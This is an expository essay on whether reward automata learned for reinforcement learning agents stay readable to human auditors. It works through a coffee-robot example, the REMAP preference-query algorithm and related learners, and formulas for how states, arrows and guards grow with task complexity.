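# Whether learned reward automata stay readable to people as tasks grow complex

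## What a reward automaton is and why people expect to be able to check it

A reward automaton is a small state diagram that specifies which sequences of events earn reward for an AI agent. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns the behaviour that earns the most reward. During training, the reward is usually the agent's only information about what people want, so an error in it can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal.

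Engineers can draw a reward automaton by hand, but Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, describe this work as laborious and prone to specification errors. That is a common reason for having a program produce the automaton instead. The program may start from recorded behaviour, a task description in ordinary language, or judgements about which of two runs was better, as in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023). Someone who draws an automaton by hand at least knows what they were trying to express, but a person checking a learned one has to work out its meaning from the diagram and then decide whether it is safe to train an agent on it.

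### Rewards that depend on history

The textbook model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. Its reward function r(s, a, s′) depends only on the latest step, in which the agent took action a in state s and reached state s′. Researchers call such a reward Markovian. Many ordinary instructions call for rewards that also depend on earlier steps. Gaon and Brafman's *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* gives the example of a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. In the mining task from Corazza, Gavran and Neider's *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2022), bringing ore to the marketplace earns a reward only if the agent picked up its equipment first.

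What the state records partly determines whether a reward depends on history. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses an office laid out as a 12 by 9 grid, where the state is the robot's position. Position alone doesn't determine whether arriving at the office deserves a reward, because that also depends on whether the robot visited the coffee machine on the way. Adding "has coffee" to the state solves the problem. A reward automaton supplies that kind of memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), the standard reference, shows that a reward that is non-Markovian over environment states becomes Markovian over pairs of an environment state and an automaton state, so ordinary learning algorithms work on the pairs.

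An automaton's finite memory limits which rewards it can express. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, one state is enough for any Markovian reward, and more states can express any reward that depends on which of finitely many regular patterns the history matches. An automaton cannot keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has visited a place.

### Propositions, labels and guards

The most studied kind of reward automaton is the reward machine, which takes as input a drastically simplified account of what happened. This account is built from propositions, which are named events or facts that are true or false at each step, such as "has reached the office". The set of propositions that are true at one step is that step's label, so p propositions allow 2^p different labels. A labelling function turns raw environment states into labels. In a grid world, it can be a simple lookup of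 the robot's position. In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), it is a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in both images and text, which predicts from a picture whether each proposition holds. Running the labelling function over a whole trajectory gives a sequence of labels called a trace, which is the only information the automaton receives.

With P for the set of propositions and 2^P for the set of all labels, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, P, δ, σ⟩:

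- U is a finite set of machine states, the nodes of the diagram. A machine state records progress on the task and is a different thing from a state of the environment.
- u₀ is the machine state at the start.
- δ : U × 2^P → U gives the next machine state for every combination of machine state and label.
- σ : U × 2^P → ℝ gives the reward for the same combinations.

This is close to the definition in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019). Parac and colleagues also specify an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for irrecoverable failure.

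Since δ has an entry for every combination of machine state and label, a full table has |U| × 2^p entries. Diagrams use guards to avoid drawing a separate arrow for each entry. A guard is a Boolean formula over the propositions, and one arrow stands for every label that satisfies its guard.

### The coffee robot in full

For example, a robot might have to fetch coffee, bring it to an office and never cross a wet floor. Three propositions cover the task: c (the robot is at the coffee machine), o (it is at the office) and w (it is on a wet floor). That makes 2³ = 8 labels, from {} (none true) to {c, o, w} (all true). The machine has four states, "no coffee" (the start), "has coffee", "done" and "failed", so its table has 4 × 8 = 32 entries. Each cell below gives the next state, and the reward if it isn't 0.

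| Label | From "no coffee" | From "has coffee" | From "done" | From "failed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {} | no coffee | has coffee | done | failed |
| {c} | has coffee | has coffee | done | failed |
| {o} | no coffee | done, reward 1 | done | failed |
| {c, o} | has coffee | done, reward 1 | done | failed |
| {w} | failed | failed | done | failed |
| {c, w} | failed | failed | done | failed |
| {o, w} | failed | failed | done | failed |
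| {c, o, w} | failed | failed | done | failed |

The 16 entries in the two right-hand columns are self-loops, so once the machine is in "done" or "failed" it stays there. Only two of the 32 entries give a nonzero reward.

Guards make the drawing much smaller. Writing ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the state "no coffee" has three arrows: w leads to "failed", c ∧ ¬w leads to "has coffee", and ¬c ∧ ¬w loops back. "Has coffee" also has three: w leads to "failed", o ∧ ¬w leads to "done" with reward 1, and ¬o ∧ ¬w loops back. With one loop each on "done" and "failed", the drawing has eight arrows. The closest published example is the office task of Toro Icarte and colleagues, in which the robot must avoid breaking decorations and the arrow that gives the reward has the same kind of guard, "office and no decoration".

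On the trace {}, {c}, {}, {o}, the machine stays in "no coffee" after the empty label, moves to "has coffee" on {c}, stays there on the next empty label, and moves to "done" on {o}. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1. If the third label is {w} instead, the trace is {}, {c}, {w}, {o}, and the machine moves from "has coffee" to "failed" on {w}. Arriving at the office then has no effect, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0.

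Even a machine this small includes details that the English instruction leaves open. A robot that crosses a wet floor forfeits the reward but receives no further penalty, so it ends with the same total as a robot that never moves. And since "done" is final, a robot that delivers the coffee and then walks home through a puddle keeps its reward. Either result could be a mistake, depending on what the owner meant by "never", which can't be determined from the diagram. Deciding this is a matter of validation, which means judging whether a specification matches what people want rather than whether a system obeys it.

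A machine with rewards on its transitions, like this one, is called a Mealy machine. A Moore machine has its outputs on the states, so every route into a state produces the same output. Hsiung and colleagues, whose algorithm returns Moore machines, point out that each kind can be converted into the other, but Toro Icarte and colleagues note that for numerical rewards a Mealy machine sometimes needs fewer states. The coffee robot is an example. Its Mealy machine gives a reward of 1 on arrival in "done" and 0 on every later step. A Moore machine that gives the same rewards step by step has to replace "done" with two states, "just delivered" with output 1 and "delivered earlier" with output 0, which makes five states in all. Four are enough if the episode stops at delivery, or if the output is a verdict on the whole trace so far. An auditor who compares machines by their number of states therefore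 needs to know which kind each one is.

### The argument for auditing by eye

Toro Icarte and colleagues argued for making the reward function "visible" to the learning agent, which could exploit the structure and learn from less experience. Claims about human readers also appear in the literature, though they are often brief. Parac and colleagues write that the structure of a reward machine (RM) "is interpretable". Parac, Ardon and colleagues call reward machines "expressive, interpretable specifications of temporal task structure". Corazza and colleagues write that learning the smallest machine "contributes to the interpretability of problems with an unclear reward structure".

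In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes reward automata from task descriptions. The researchers call these automata "both interpretable and easily modifiable" because they follow a specification in natural language. However, human approval is optional in their pipeline, and they used another language model to score the automata that various models had generated for 1,000 tasks. A survey found that interpretability claims of this kind are mostly not tested on people.

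In *CEDAR*, Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi (2026) make the most developed case that automata can be checked. They argue that the free-form programs written by language-model agents are hard to inspect formally, whereas an automaton allows exact operations such as replaying a trace on it, combining it with a second automaton that encodes a constraint, or repairing it from a counterexample. They tested this in the game Minecraft with the instruction to collect diamonds but sleep at night. Their agent found a diamond and kept to the constraint in all five trials. Two program-writing agents, each tried with and without built-in run-time checks, never did both in the same run. Five trials per condition is few, but the failures have a clear cause: the checks acted only when a running program handed back control, and by then night could have begun. The experiment supports using automata to enforce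 constraints, but it has little bearing on whether a person can understand an automaton by looking at it.

The claim that a person can audit a learned reward automaton before training rests on four premises:

1. The automaton is small enough to read.
2. A reader understands what it rewards.
3. The data single out this automaton.
4. The errors that matter show up in it.

The argument needs all of them, and they can fail separately.

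The coffee machine is easily small enough to check, and learning algorithms often favour small automata. Xu and colleagues, for example, look for a minimal automaton, meaning one with the fewest states among all those that agree with every item in the data. But Corazza and colleagues warn that when rewards are noisy, existing methods may produce a disproportionately large automaton because it fits the noise.

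The premise that the data single out one automaton is doubtful. Shehab and colleagues call their version of the learning problem ill-posed because several reward machines can make the same behaviour optimal. In *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues draw three machines for a task about finding cookies. All three give the same reward, but one provides the agent with no useful memory of the task, another divides the task into three stages, and the last divides it into four. A person who saw only one of the diagrams would understand the task differently depending on which one it was.

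The differences are not always harmless. Xu and colleagues observe that two machines can agree on every label sequence that can arise in the environment but disagree on others. Suppose that office floors in the coffee robot's training building are never wet, so o and w are never true together. Suppose also that we change the guard on the rewarding arrow from o ∧ ¬w to o, and let w lead from "has coffee" to "failed" only when o is false. The altered machine gives the same rewards as the original on every run in that building. But in a building with a wet office floor, the trace {c}, {o, w} gets a reward of 0 from the original and 1 from the altered machine. A trace to which two automata give different rewards is called a distinguishing trace.

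Some errors lie in the detector and don't show up in the automaton. A wrong label can trigger a wrong transition, so Parac, Ardon and colleagues treat the vision-language model in their system as unreliable and track a probability for each machine state instead of assuming the machine is in a single one. If the coffee robot's detector misses puddles on dark tiles, the robot will walk through them even though the diagram is correct.

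Other errors come from the choice of propositions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that when their system leaves out a predicate it needs, the learned automaton can reach its accepting state without capturing the full instruction. Their guarantees apply to the learned automata but don't cover whether those automata match the original wording. Without w, the automaton in the coffee example has three states and 12 entries. It is easier to read than the correct one, but a reader couldn't tell from it that wet floors matter.

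### Three meanings of "inspectable"

The remaining premise, that a reader understands what the automaton rewards, covers at least three abilities: following one trace through the diagram to work out its reward, predicting in general which behaviour the automaton allows, and finding a fault. Papers that call reward machines interpretable seldom specify which ability they mean, and safety depends on being able to find faults.

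The altered coffee machine shows how separate the three can be. Both of the four-step traces above give the same rewards on it as on the original, so a reader could follow them correctly and notice nothing wrong. A reader who memorized the altered rules could predict the machine's reward for any trace, including the one that ends on a wet office floor, and might still approve the machine. To catch the fault, the reader would also have to compare the rules with what the owner wanted and think of the one situation where the two differ.

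Experiments on other kinds of model suggest that the gap is real. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model in a series of experiments. The model used either two or eight features of the apartment, and some participants could see its coefficients while others could not. Everyone in the main comparison saw the same predictions. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But the model priced two unusual apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, far too high, and people who could see the coefficients were less likely to correct those prices. The researchers suspected information overload. In a later experiment they added a note that flagged the unusual apartments as outliers,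 and the disadvantage nearly disappeared.

These participants were members of the public looking at linear price formulas, and a trained auditor with a state diagram may well do better. We still can't conclude that someone who predicts a model's output well would also catch its mistakes. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a study of how people understand explanations of a time-series classifier, likewise treats prediction as one component of understanding. Only some of its participants became good at predicting, even with fully correct explanations. To test whether people would catch the coffee robot's mistake, we could give them the altered machine and the owner's instruction, without hinting that anything is wrong, and count how many object to the guard on the rewarding arrow.

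## Learning the automaton from comparisons

People often find it easier to judge which of two things is better than to score either one. REMAP, an algorithm by Hsiung and colleagues, relies on this. It learns a reward automaton from preference queries, in which a teacher says which of two traces is better or that they are equally good. The teacher can be a person or a program. REMAP also needs equivalence queries, in which the teacher receives a complete automaton and either accepts it or returns a counterexample, a trace on which the automaton gives the wrong output.

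REMAP is a variant of L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* uses membership queries, each of which asks whether a single trace counts as a success. It records the answers in a table and constructs an automaton once the table holds enough of them. A comparison provides less information. If a teacher prefers trace A to trace B, we know the order of their outputs but not the outputs themselves, so REMAP has to fill its table with unknowns.

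### How the algorithm works

Each row of the table represents the beginning of a trace, and each column represents a continuation. The cell where they meet represents the output that the correct automaton gives after the beginning followed by the continuation. REMAP starts without these outputs, so it fills the cells with variables, which is why Hsiung and colleagues call the table symbolic. The automaton's states come from the rows, because two beginnings that lead to the same output under every continuation can share a state.

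The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. It sorts all the traces in the table from worst to best with quicksort, a standard sorting method. Each comparison in the sort is a preference query.
2. It merges the variables of traces that the teacher calls equally good. The table then contains at most as many different symbols as there are possible outputs.
3. It looks for two identical rows that stop being identical when the same label follows both beginnings. Such beginnings can't share a state, so the algorithm adds a column for the continuation that separates them, and sorts again. A table with no such pair is consistent. (This is a property of the table, and differs from an automaton's being consistent with the data.)
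4. It checks that adding one label to a listed beginning always leads to a row that matches a listed one. If an extension has a new pattern, the algorithm lists it as well and sorts again. A table with nothing missing is closed.
5. A constraint solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, assigns an output to each remaining variable.
6. The resulting automaton goes to the teacher as an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the algorithm adds it and all its beginnings as rows, records its true output and starts again.

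Every automaton that REMAP proposes is minimal: Hsiung and colleagues prove that no smaller one fits the answers collected so far.

### A run on the coffee robot

Suppose the output for a whole trace is 1 if the robot has reached "done" and 0 otherwise. The correct Moore machine then has four states.

The table starts with the empty trace and its eight one-label extensions. None of these nine traces delivers coffee, so the teacher calls them all equally good, and their variables merge into one. The first proposal therefore has a single state. The comparisons don't determine whether its output is 0 or 1, so the solver is free to choose. If it chooses 0, the teacher might return the counterexample {c}, {o}, whose true output is 1. (If it chooses 1, the run may need an extra round.)

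REMAP now adds the trace {c} and the trace {c}, {o} as rows, which brings the table to 25 traces. The teacher's answers divide these into 10 successes and 15 non-successes. The rows for the empty trace and for {c} are identical, since neither is a success yet. But adding {o} produces a success only after {c}, so the table is inconsistent and {o} becomes a new column. At 47 traces, the table is closed and consistent, with three different rows. The second proposal has the states "no coffee", "has coffee" and "done".

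This machine has no "failed" state. A robot that has crossed a wet floor has not succeeded, and it won't succeed by going straight to the office. The same is true of a robot that has just started, so the rows match and the machine returns to "no coffee" whenever the robot touches a wet floor. The robot can then fetch coffee, take it to the office and earn the reward. All the comparisons so far fit this machine, so the fault appears only in the equivalence query, when the teacher returns the counterexample {w}, {c}, {o}, whose true output is 0.

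After adding this counterexample and its beginnings, REMAP finds that {w} and the empty trace behave differently once {c}, {o} follows. That continuation becomes a third column, and the table now has four different rows:

| Beginning | Output now | Output after {o} | Output after {c}, {o} | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty trace | 0 | 0 | 1 | no coffee |
| {c} | 0 | 1 | 1 | has coffee |
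| {c}, {o} | 1 | 1 | 1 | done |
| {w} | 0 | 0 | 0 | failed |

The third proposal is correct. The run took three equivalence queries and ended with 135 different traces in the table.

### How many questions it takes

Each rejected proposal leads to at least one new state or fixes the value of at least one more output. For a target with n states and |outputs| possible outputs, REMAP therefore needs at most n + |outputs| − 1 equivalence queries, which is five for the coffee robot. The number of preference queries is O(mn² ln(mn²)), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

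This formula treats the number of labels as a constant, which hides an important cost. The underlying limit on the number of different traces in the table is

(n + m(n + |outputs| − 1)) × (1 + |labels|) × n.

The first factor limits the number of listed beginnings, which come from closing the table and from counterexamples. The second counts each beginning together with its one-label extensions, and the third limits the number of columns. With four states, two outputs, eight labels (three propositions) and counterexamples of up to five steps, the limit is (4 + 5 × 5) × 9 × 4 = 1,044 traces. With 20 states, two outputs, 64 labels (six propositions) and counterexamples of up to 20 steps, it is 440 × 65 × 20 = 572,000. These are worst cases, and the run above stayed far below its limit. But each new proposition doubles the number of labels, which nearly doubles the limit. If the coffee machine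 still had four states, a fourth proposition would raise the limit from 1,044 to 1,972.

Hsiung and colleagues found in experiments that a table with N traces took about 0.21 N ln N comparisons. At that rate, 135 traces take about 140 comparisons, 1,044 take about 1,500, and 572,000 take about 1.6 million. At ten seconds each, 1,500 comparisons would take a person about four hours, and 1.6 million would take more than two working years. L* would need N membership queries for the same table, so large tables require more comparisons than membership queries, though each comparison is easier to answer.

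Equivalence queries are a bigger obstacle for a human teacher. To accept an automaton, the teacher has to know that it is right on every possible trace, which is what an auditor hopes to establish by reading the diagram. REMAP therefore guarantees a correct result only if the teacher can already make that judgment without error.

Hsiung and colleagues also offer a version that replaces this judgement with random tests. The teacher draws traces from some probability distribution and accepts the automaton if it gives the right output on all of them. The result is probably approximately correct: with probability at least 1 − d, the final automaton is wrong on at most a fraction ε of traces from that distribution. The k-th equivalence query needs at least

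(1/ε) × (ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

traces. For ε = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the first query needs 100 × (3.00 + 0.69), or about 369 traces, and each later query needs about 69 more than the one before. If the coffee robot used all five of its possible queries, the total would be about 2,540. For each trace, the teacher has to know whether one particular output is right. That is the kind of question that preference queries were supposed to replace.

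The guarantee also depends on where the traces come from. The altered coffee machine from earlier rewards a delivery to an office with a wet floor. In the REMAP experiments, the sampled traces had an average length of five, and every label was equally likely at each step. About 8% of such traces would expose the altered machine, so a test with 369 of them would almost certainly detect it. Traces recorded in the training building, where office floors are never wet, would not expose it, even though the guarantee would still be true.

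### What the experiments tested

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks with known reward machines. Four came from OfficeWorld, where a robot might have to collect coffee and mail and deliver them to a room. Ten came from CraftWorld, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and builds things in a set order. They ran the algorithm 100 times on each task. With exact equivalence queries, it always found the correct machine, as expected from the proof. With random tests, its success rate approached 100% as the number of test traces per query rose. They also trained agents on the learned machines, and the reward these agents lost through errors in the machines fell towards zero.

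The appendix shows the sizes of these machines only in plots, so it is hard to tell how large they were. The sizes it gives in numbers (3, 5, 8, 11 and 14 states) are from separate tests on simple patterns of letters. The abstract's claim that REMAP "scales to large automata" is therefore difficult to assess for reward machines.

The appendix reports that six of the ten CraftWorld machines, which other researchers had specified by hand, were ambiguous. From certain states, one arrow applied when proposition a was true and another when b was true, but nothing specified which to follow when both were true. Hsiung and colleagues had to add a state for that case. The finding matters to auditors because the machines were established benchmarks by then, and their designers' ability to read them had not prevented the ambiguity.

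The tests do not show how REMAP would work with a human teacher, because the teacher was a program that held the correct automaton. To answer a preference query, it ran both traces through that automaton and compared the outputs, so its answers never contradicted each other. A person would make mistakes, and a sorting method asks few redundant questions that could reveal them. Someone who overlooked the puddle in {c}, {o, w} might call that trace as good as {c}, {o}. If no later comparison contradicted that answer, the error would stay in the table at least until the next equivalence query.

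The teacher also supplied the true output for each counterexample, which gives more information than a preference. In the coffee example this adds nothing, because an output that should not be 0 has to be 1. But if the possible rewards were 0, 1, 5 and 20, the teacher would have to supply the exact number.

The program also simplified the task by ranking traces by their final output instead of their total reward. This can produce rankings that no person would give. The original coffee machine gives a reward only at the moment of delivery, so a robot that delivers the coffee and then stands still for one step would rank no higher than a robot that never moves. The run above avoided this by using a verdict that stays at 1 after delivery, but someone would have to choose that verdict in advance.

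Finally, the table includes every label after every listed beginning, whether or not the label can occur. For example, {c, o} means that the robot is at the coffee machine and the office at once. A program can rank a trace with that label as easily as any other, but it isn't clear how a person should rank it.

### Other learners that use preferences

*Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories* (Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas, 2024) relaxes the restriction to final outputs. Its algorithm, Quintic, also works when the teacher ranks traces by the sum of their rewards, by a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less, or by their product. This is harder because comparing totals does not always show how two individual rewards compare. If trace A was ahead of trace B before the last step and is still ahead after it, either trace could have earned more on that step. Quintic guesses which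 rewards are equal and backtracks when a guess fails. It also works with weaker feedback, where the teacher reports only that the proposed value is wrong.

Quintic learned all 25 automata in its tests under each way of scoring, again from comparisons made by a program. On average it needed at least as many comparisons as REMAP, and it used more solver time on all but trivial targets. The "theories" in the paper's title are systems of arithmetic for reasoning about values. The set of labels is still finite, so Quintic does not remove the extra work that comes with adding propositions.

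*Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2023) combines comparisons with membership queries. It cites earlier research which found that people answer comparisons more accurately, although each answer is less informative. The method learns an automaton that accepts or rejects traces. It assumes that a teacher never prefers a trace the automaton should reject over one it should accept, so comparisons can rule out candidate automata. At each step, the program finds candidates that fit the answers so far, selects one promising question of each kind, and chooses between the two based on how burdensome each is and how useful each kind has been.

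In one of their tasks, a robot that touches water must dry itself before it recharges. As the researchers increased the penalty for membership queries, the program replaced each one with about two comparisons on average. Standard L* needed 11 membership queries for this task. The mixed method could use fewer, though it needed more queries overall.

The number of questions depended strongly on the structure of the target, so an auditor can't estimate it from the number of states alone. One family of automata accepts any string that doesn't contain too many zeros in a row. When membership queries were weighted eight times as heavily as comparisons, a three-state automaton from this family took an average of about five membership queries and 34 comparisons, and a six-state automaton took about 24 and 219. By contrast, a 40-state automaton that only counts the length of its input took about 19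 membership queries and eight comparisons when the two were weighted equally. It also took about 23 equivalence queries, which Shah and colleagues describe as highly informative in this case.

Their method tolerates some wrong answers. If a teacher prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the program detects the contradiction and drops the answers responsible. In a test with simulated errors, it needed more questions as the error rate rose. This check can't detect a wrong answer that contradicts no other answer, so the researchers suggest finishing with a round of redundant questions.

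In all these methods, the learner chooses its own questions. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied learning from existing comparisons. They also let the teacher call two traces incomparable, which REMAP does not allow. In their example, a robot pollinates a garden, and its owner has no view on whether visiting only tulips is better than visiting two other kinds of flower. The coffee robot's owner might be unable to say whether doing nothing is better than delivering coffee across a wet floor.

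They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether an automaton with at most k states fits a given set of comparisons, so no known algorithm can find the smallest one efficiently in every case. Their own algorithm is efficient and recovers the correct minimal automaton if the data are rich enough. Among other things, the traces must use every transition, and the comparisons must separate every pair of different states. But these conditions refer to the true automaton, so an auditor who has only the comparisons can't check whether they hold.

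A learner doesn't need preferences if the environment already provides rewards. In *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020), an agent answers the membership queries of an L*-style algorithm by trying to produce the required sequence of labels and observing the reward. This can save training time, but it recovers a reward function that someone has already built, so it doesn't help to find out what people want.

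No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have learned the structure of an automaton from comparisons by real people. We therefore don't know how often people would contradict themselves when making these comparisons, or how many they would answer carefully. The closest recent work addresses different problems. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) presents a method for learning from human feedback and applies it to robot navigation and Formula 1 results. But an expert must first write the task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always or eventually, and the method learns only how much weight each part should get. *RLAF* (2025) starts from a finished automaton and uses it to generate preferences for training an agent, with no human involved.

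## Measuring how fast the automaton grows

Auditing by eye works only if the automaton is small enough to read. The usual measure of size is the number of machine states, but two automata with the same number of states can require very different amounts of reading. An auditor should count four things:

- machine states
- arrows, meaning transitions from one state to a different one, without the self-loops
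- literals in the guards, where a literal is a proposition or its negation, so o ∧ ¬w has two
- paths to success, meaning the different routes from the start to a successful end, again without loops

By these measures, the coffee robot's machine has four states, four arrows, six literals and one path. Parac and colleagues use almost the same task, in which a robot must bring coffee to an office without touching certain squares. Their machine also has four states, but five arrows, ten literals and two paths. The extra arrow runs straight from the start to success, and applies when "coffee machine" and "office" are true at the same step. In that case, the first machine only moves to "has coffee". So the two machines have the same number of states but different rules for what counts as a delivery.

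Even together, the four counts can't show whether a machine is correct. The altered coffee machine rewards a delivery to an office with a wet floor, but it has the same counts as the original because one guard lost a literal and another gained one.

### How the task sets the number of states

Under REMAP's rule, two beginnings of a trace can share a state only if every continuation leads to the same result from both. This rule also gives the size of the smallest machine for a given type of task.

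If a robot must complete k steps in a fixed order, the automaton has to track how many are complete. That number runs from 0 to k, so the automaton needs k + 1 states. Counting to N likewise takes N + 1 states. This growth is slow, but counting to 500 still takes 501 states that differ only in the count they represent.

*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes reward machines that get their memory from a runtime monitor, a program that checks events against a specification as they happen. In one test, the agent saw the number N once instead of seeing the letter A repeated N times. Agents with monitor-based machines learned the task for every N tested, while agents with counting reward automata learned it for only some. A monitor-based machine can replace a long chain of states with a variable, but the auditor then has to understand a small program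 as well as a diagram.

The automaton grows much faster when the robot can collect the items in any order. The automaton has to track which items the robot already has, and with k items there are 2^k possible sets. No two sets can share a state, because some list of further items always completes one and not the other. Each item is missing from half of the sets, so there are k × 2^(k−1) arrows for collecting a single item. Three items need 8 states and 12 arrows, and ten items need 1,024 states and 5,120 arrows. If the robot can pick up several items in one step, the extra arrows bring the total to 3^k − 2^k, which is 19 for three items and 58,025 for ten.

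When a task has independent requirements, the numbers of states they need multiply. Delivering coffee to one office takes three states (ignoring wet floors), and so does delivering a parcel to another. An automaton for both needs 3 × 3 = 9 states to cover every combination of progress.

| Task | States | Arrows | Paths to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| k steps in a fixed order | k + 1 | k | 1 |
| One event N times | N + 1 | N | 1 |
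| k items in any order, one at a time | 2^k | k × 2^(k−1) | k! |
| r independent errands of two steps each, one step at a time | 3^r | 2r × 3^(r−1) | (2r)! / 2^r |

A prohibition such as "never cross a wet floor" adds only one state, plus an arrow to it from every unfinished state. The prohibition has two states of its own, "not yet" and "violated", which would double the size of the automaton if every combination stayed separate. But all the combinations that include a violation behave alike, so they merge into a single failure state.

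Suppose that the coffee robot must also fetch milk and sugar, in any order, before it goes to the office. The machine now has ten states, eight for the ingredients plus "done" and "failed". It has 21 arrows, of which 12 are for picking things up, one is for the delivery and eight lead to "failed". Six paths lead to "done". A fixed order would need only six states and eight arrows. An owner who writes "in any order" may not realise how much this adds to the diagram.

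Independent requirements are one reason automatic translation can produce unreadable machines. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, warn that turning temporal logic into reward machines typically produces large automata, which can obscure the original task. Their framework can run several machines side by side and add up their weighted rewards. Four errands would then take 12 states across four diagrams, instead of 81 states in one. However, a sum of rewards differs from a single reward for finishing everything, since an agent can skip one errand and still collect the rewards for the other three.

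Learned machines can be compared with these formulas. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) had agents learn machines for tasks in CraftWorld, where lava on some grids ended the episode in failure. For two events in order, the formulas give four states, including the failure state, and four arrows, and the learned machines had the same numbers. For two items in any order followed by a third event, the formulas give six states and nine arrows. The learned machines had six states but averaged 9.2 to 9.6 arrows, so some had an arrow that the task doesn't need. The averages don't show which arrow it was. It could be harmless, such as a shortcut for picking up both items in one step, which can't happen in CraftWorld, but an auditor would have to check.

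A machine can also have too few states. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, studied an agent that had to bring both coffee and mail to an office. Since the agent can collect them in either order, the machine needs 2² = 4 states before the delivery. The learned machines averaged about 3.2, because the agent sometimes settled on one order and never tried the other. An auditor might wrongly conclude from such a machine that the task is simple.

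### How propositions add labels

Each extra proposition doubles the size of the full table, even if it adds no states. Parac and colleagues' machine uses eight propositions, so its table has 4 × 256 = 1,024 entries, compared with 32 for the coffee robot. Drawn with guards, the two diagrams still look much alike.

The saving is clear in WaterWorld, where an agent moves among balls of six colours and can touch several at once. One task is to touch red and then green. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues use formulas as guards, so their machine needs only two edges, "red" and "green". A machine that gives each label its own edge needs 64, because 32 of the 64 possible labels include red and 32 include green.

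Guards become longer when several events could trigger different arrows from the same state. At most one guard can hold at a time, or the next state would be ambiguous. This is why the coffee robot's guard for picking up coffee is c ∧ ¬w rather than c. If m arrows leave a state and each guard has to exclude all the events that take priority over it, the guards contain 1 + 2 + … + m literals. Ten arrows would need 55 literals, 45 of them negations. A designer can drop these negations if the events never happen together, but the guards are then safe only as long as that remains true.

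Many labels may never occur. Shehab and colleagues point out that an environment can't produce more different labels than it has states. A robot whose state is its position on a 12 by 9 grid can therefore encounter at most 108 labels, even if its propositions allow 256. If the robot stays on that grid, an auditor can save work by checking only the labels it can encounter there.

### Why learners return different machines for the same task

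The formulas give the size of the smallest correct machine, but a learner may return a much larger one, depending on its objective. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared four learners on MilkBucket, a CraftWorld task that requires three events in a fixed order, two to make a bucket and then one to fill it. They used an open 7 by 7 grid without lava and averaged the results over five runs.

They compared their own method, LHRM, with JIRP (Xu, Gavran and colleagues), LRM (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues) and DeepSynth (Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues, *Symbolic Task Inference in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). They restricted LHRM to flat automata for this comparison.

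| Learner | What it looks for | Learning time | States | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHRM, flat | smallest machine that fits the results | 3.2 s | 4 | 3 |
| JIRP | smallest machine that fits the results | 17.1 s | 4 | 3 |
| LRM | good prediction of the next label | 347.5 s | 4 | 14 |
| DeepSynth | good prediction of the next label | 325.6 s | 13.4 | 93.2 |

LHRM and JIRP returned the machine that the formula for three steps predicts. LRM's machines had just as many states but more than four times as many arrows, so the state count alone would have been misleading. DeepSynth's machines, in the words of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, "barely reflect the task's structure". (A hierarchy, in which one machine calls another, took only 1.5 seconds to learn.)

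The difference comes from the learners' objectives. LHRM and JIRP require a machine that gives the right result for every trace, so the machine can leave out events that don't affect the result. DeepSynth and LRM are designed to model which labels can follow which. On this grid the agent can step on almost any object at any time, so the order of labels mostly reflects how the agent happened to wander, and a machine that fits this order closely ends up describing that wandering.

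DeepSynth's procedure shows how this happens. It learns only from traces that occurred, so a single-state machine that allows everything would fit them perfectly. To rule this machine out, the algorithm checks each proposal for short label sequences, by default two labels long, that the proposed machine allows but the traces don't contain. It forbids these and searches again, adding states when necessary. If the agent never happened to step on iron right after grass, the machine has to forbid that sequence even though the task allows it.

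Hasanbeig and colleagues found extra states in their own tests too. On three of their seven Minecraft tasks, DeepSynth's automaton has six states, while the true one has three. They explain that an agent that doesn't know the task must treat everything it saw before the reward as possibly necessary. They also argue that the extra routes do no harm, because the agent learns to abandon the worse ones during training. That may be true for the agent, but an auditor who reads the diagram before training can't tell which routes matter.

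Other methods can produce much larger automata. Hasanbeig and colleagues compared DeepSynth with state merging, an older technique that starts with a tree of all the traces and joins states that seem equivalent. On a task that only requires the agent to visit grass and then a smith's table, the smallest well-fitting automaton from state merging had 49 states. DeepSynth's had six, though three would have been enough.

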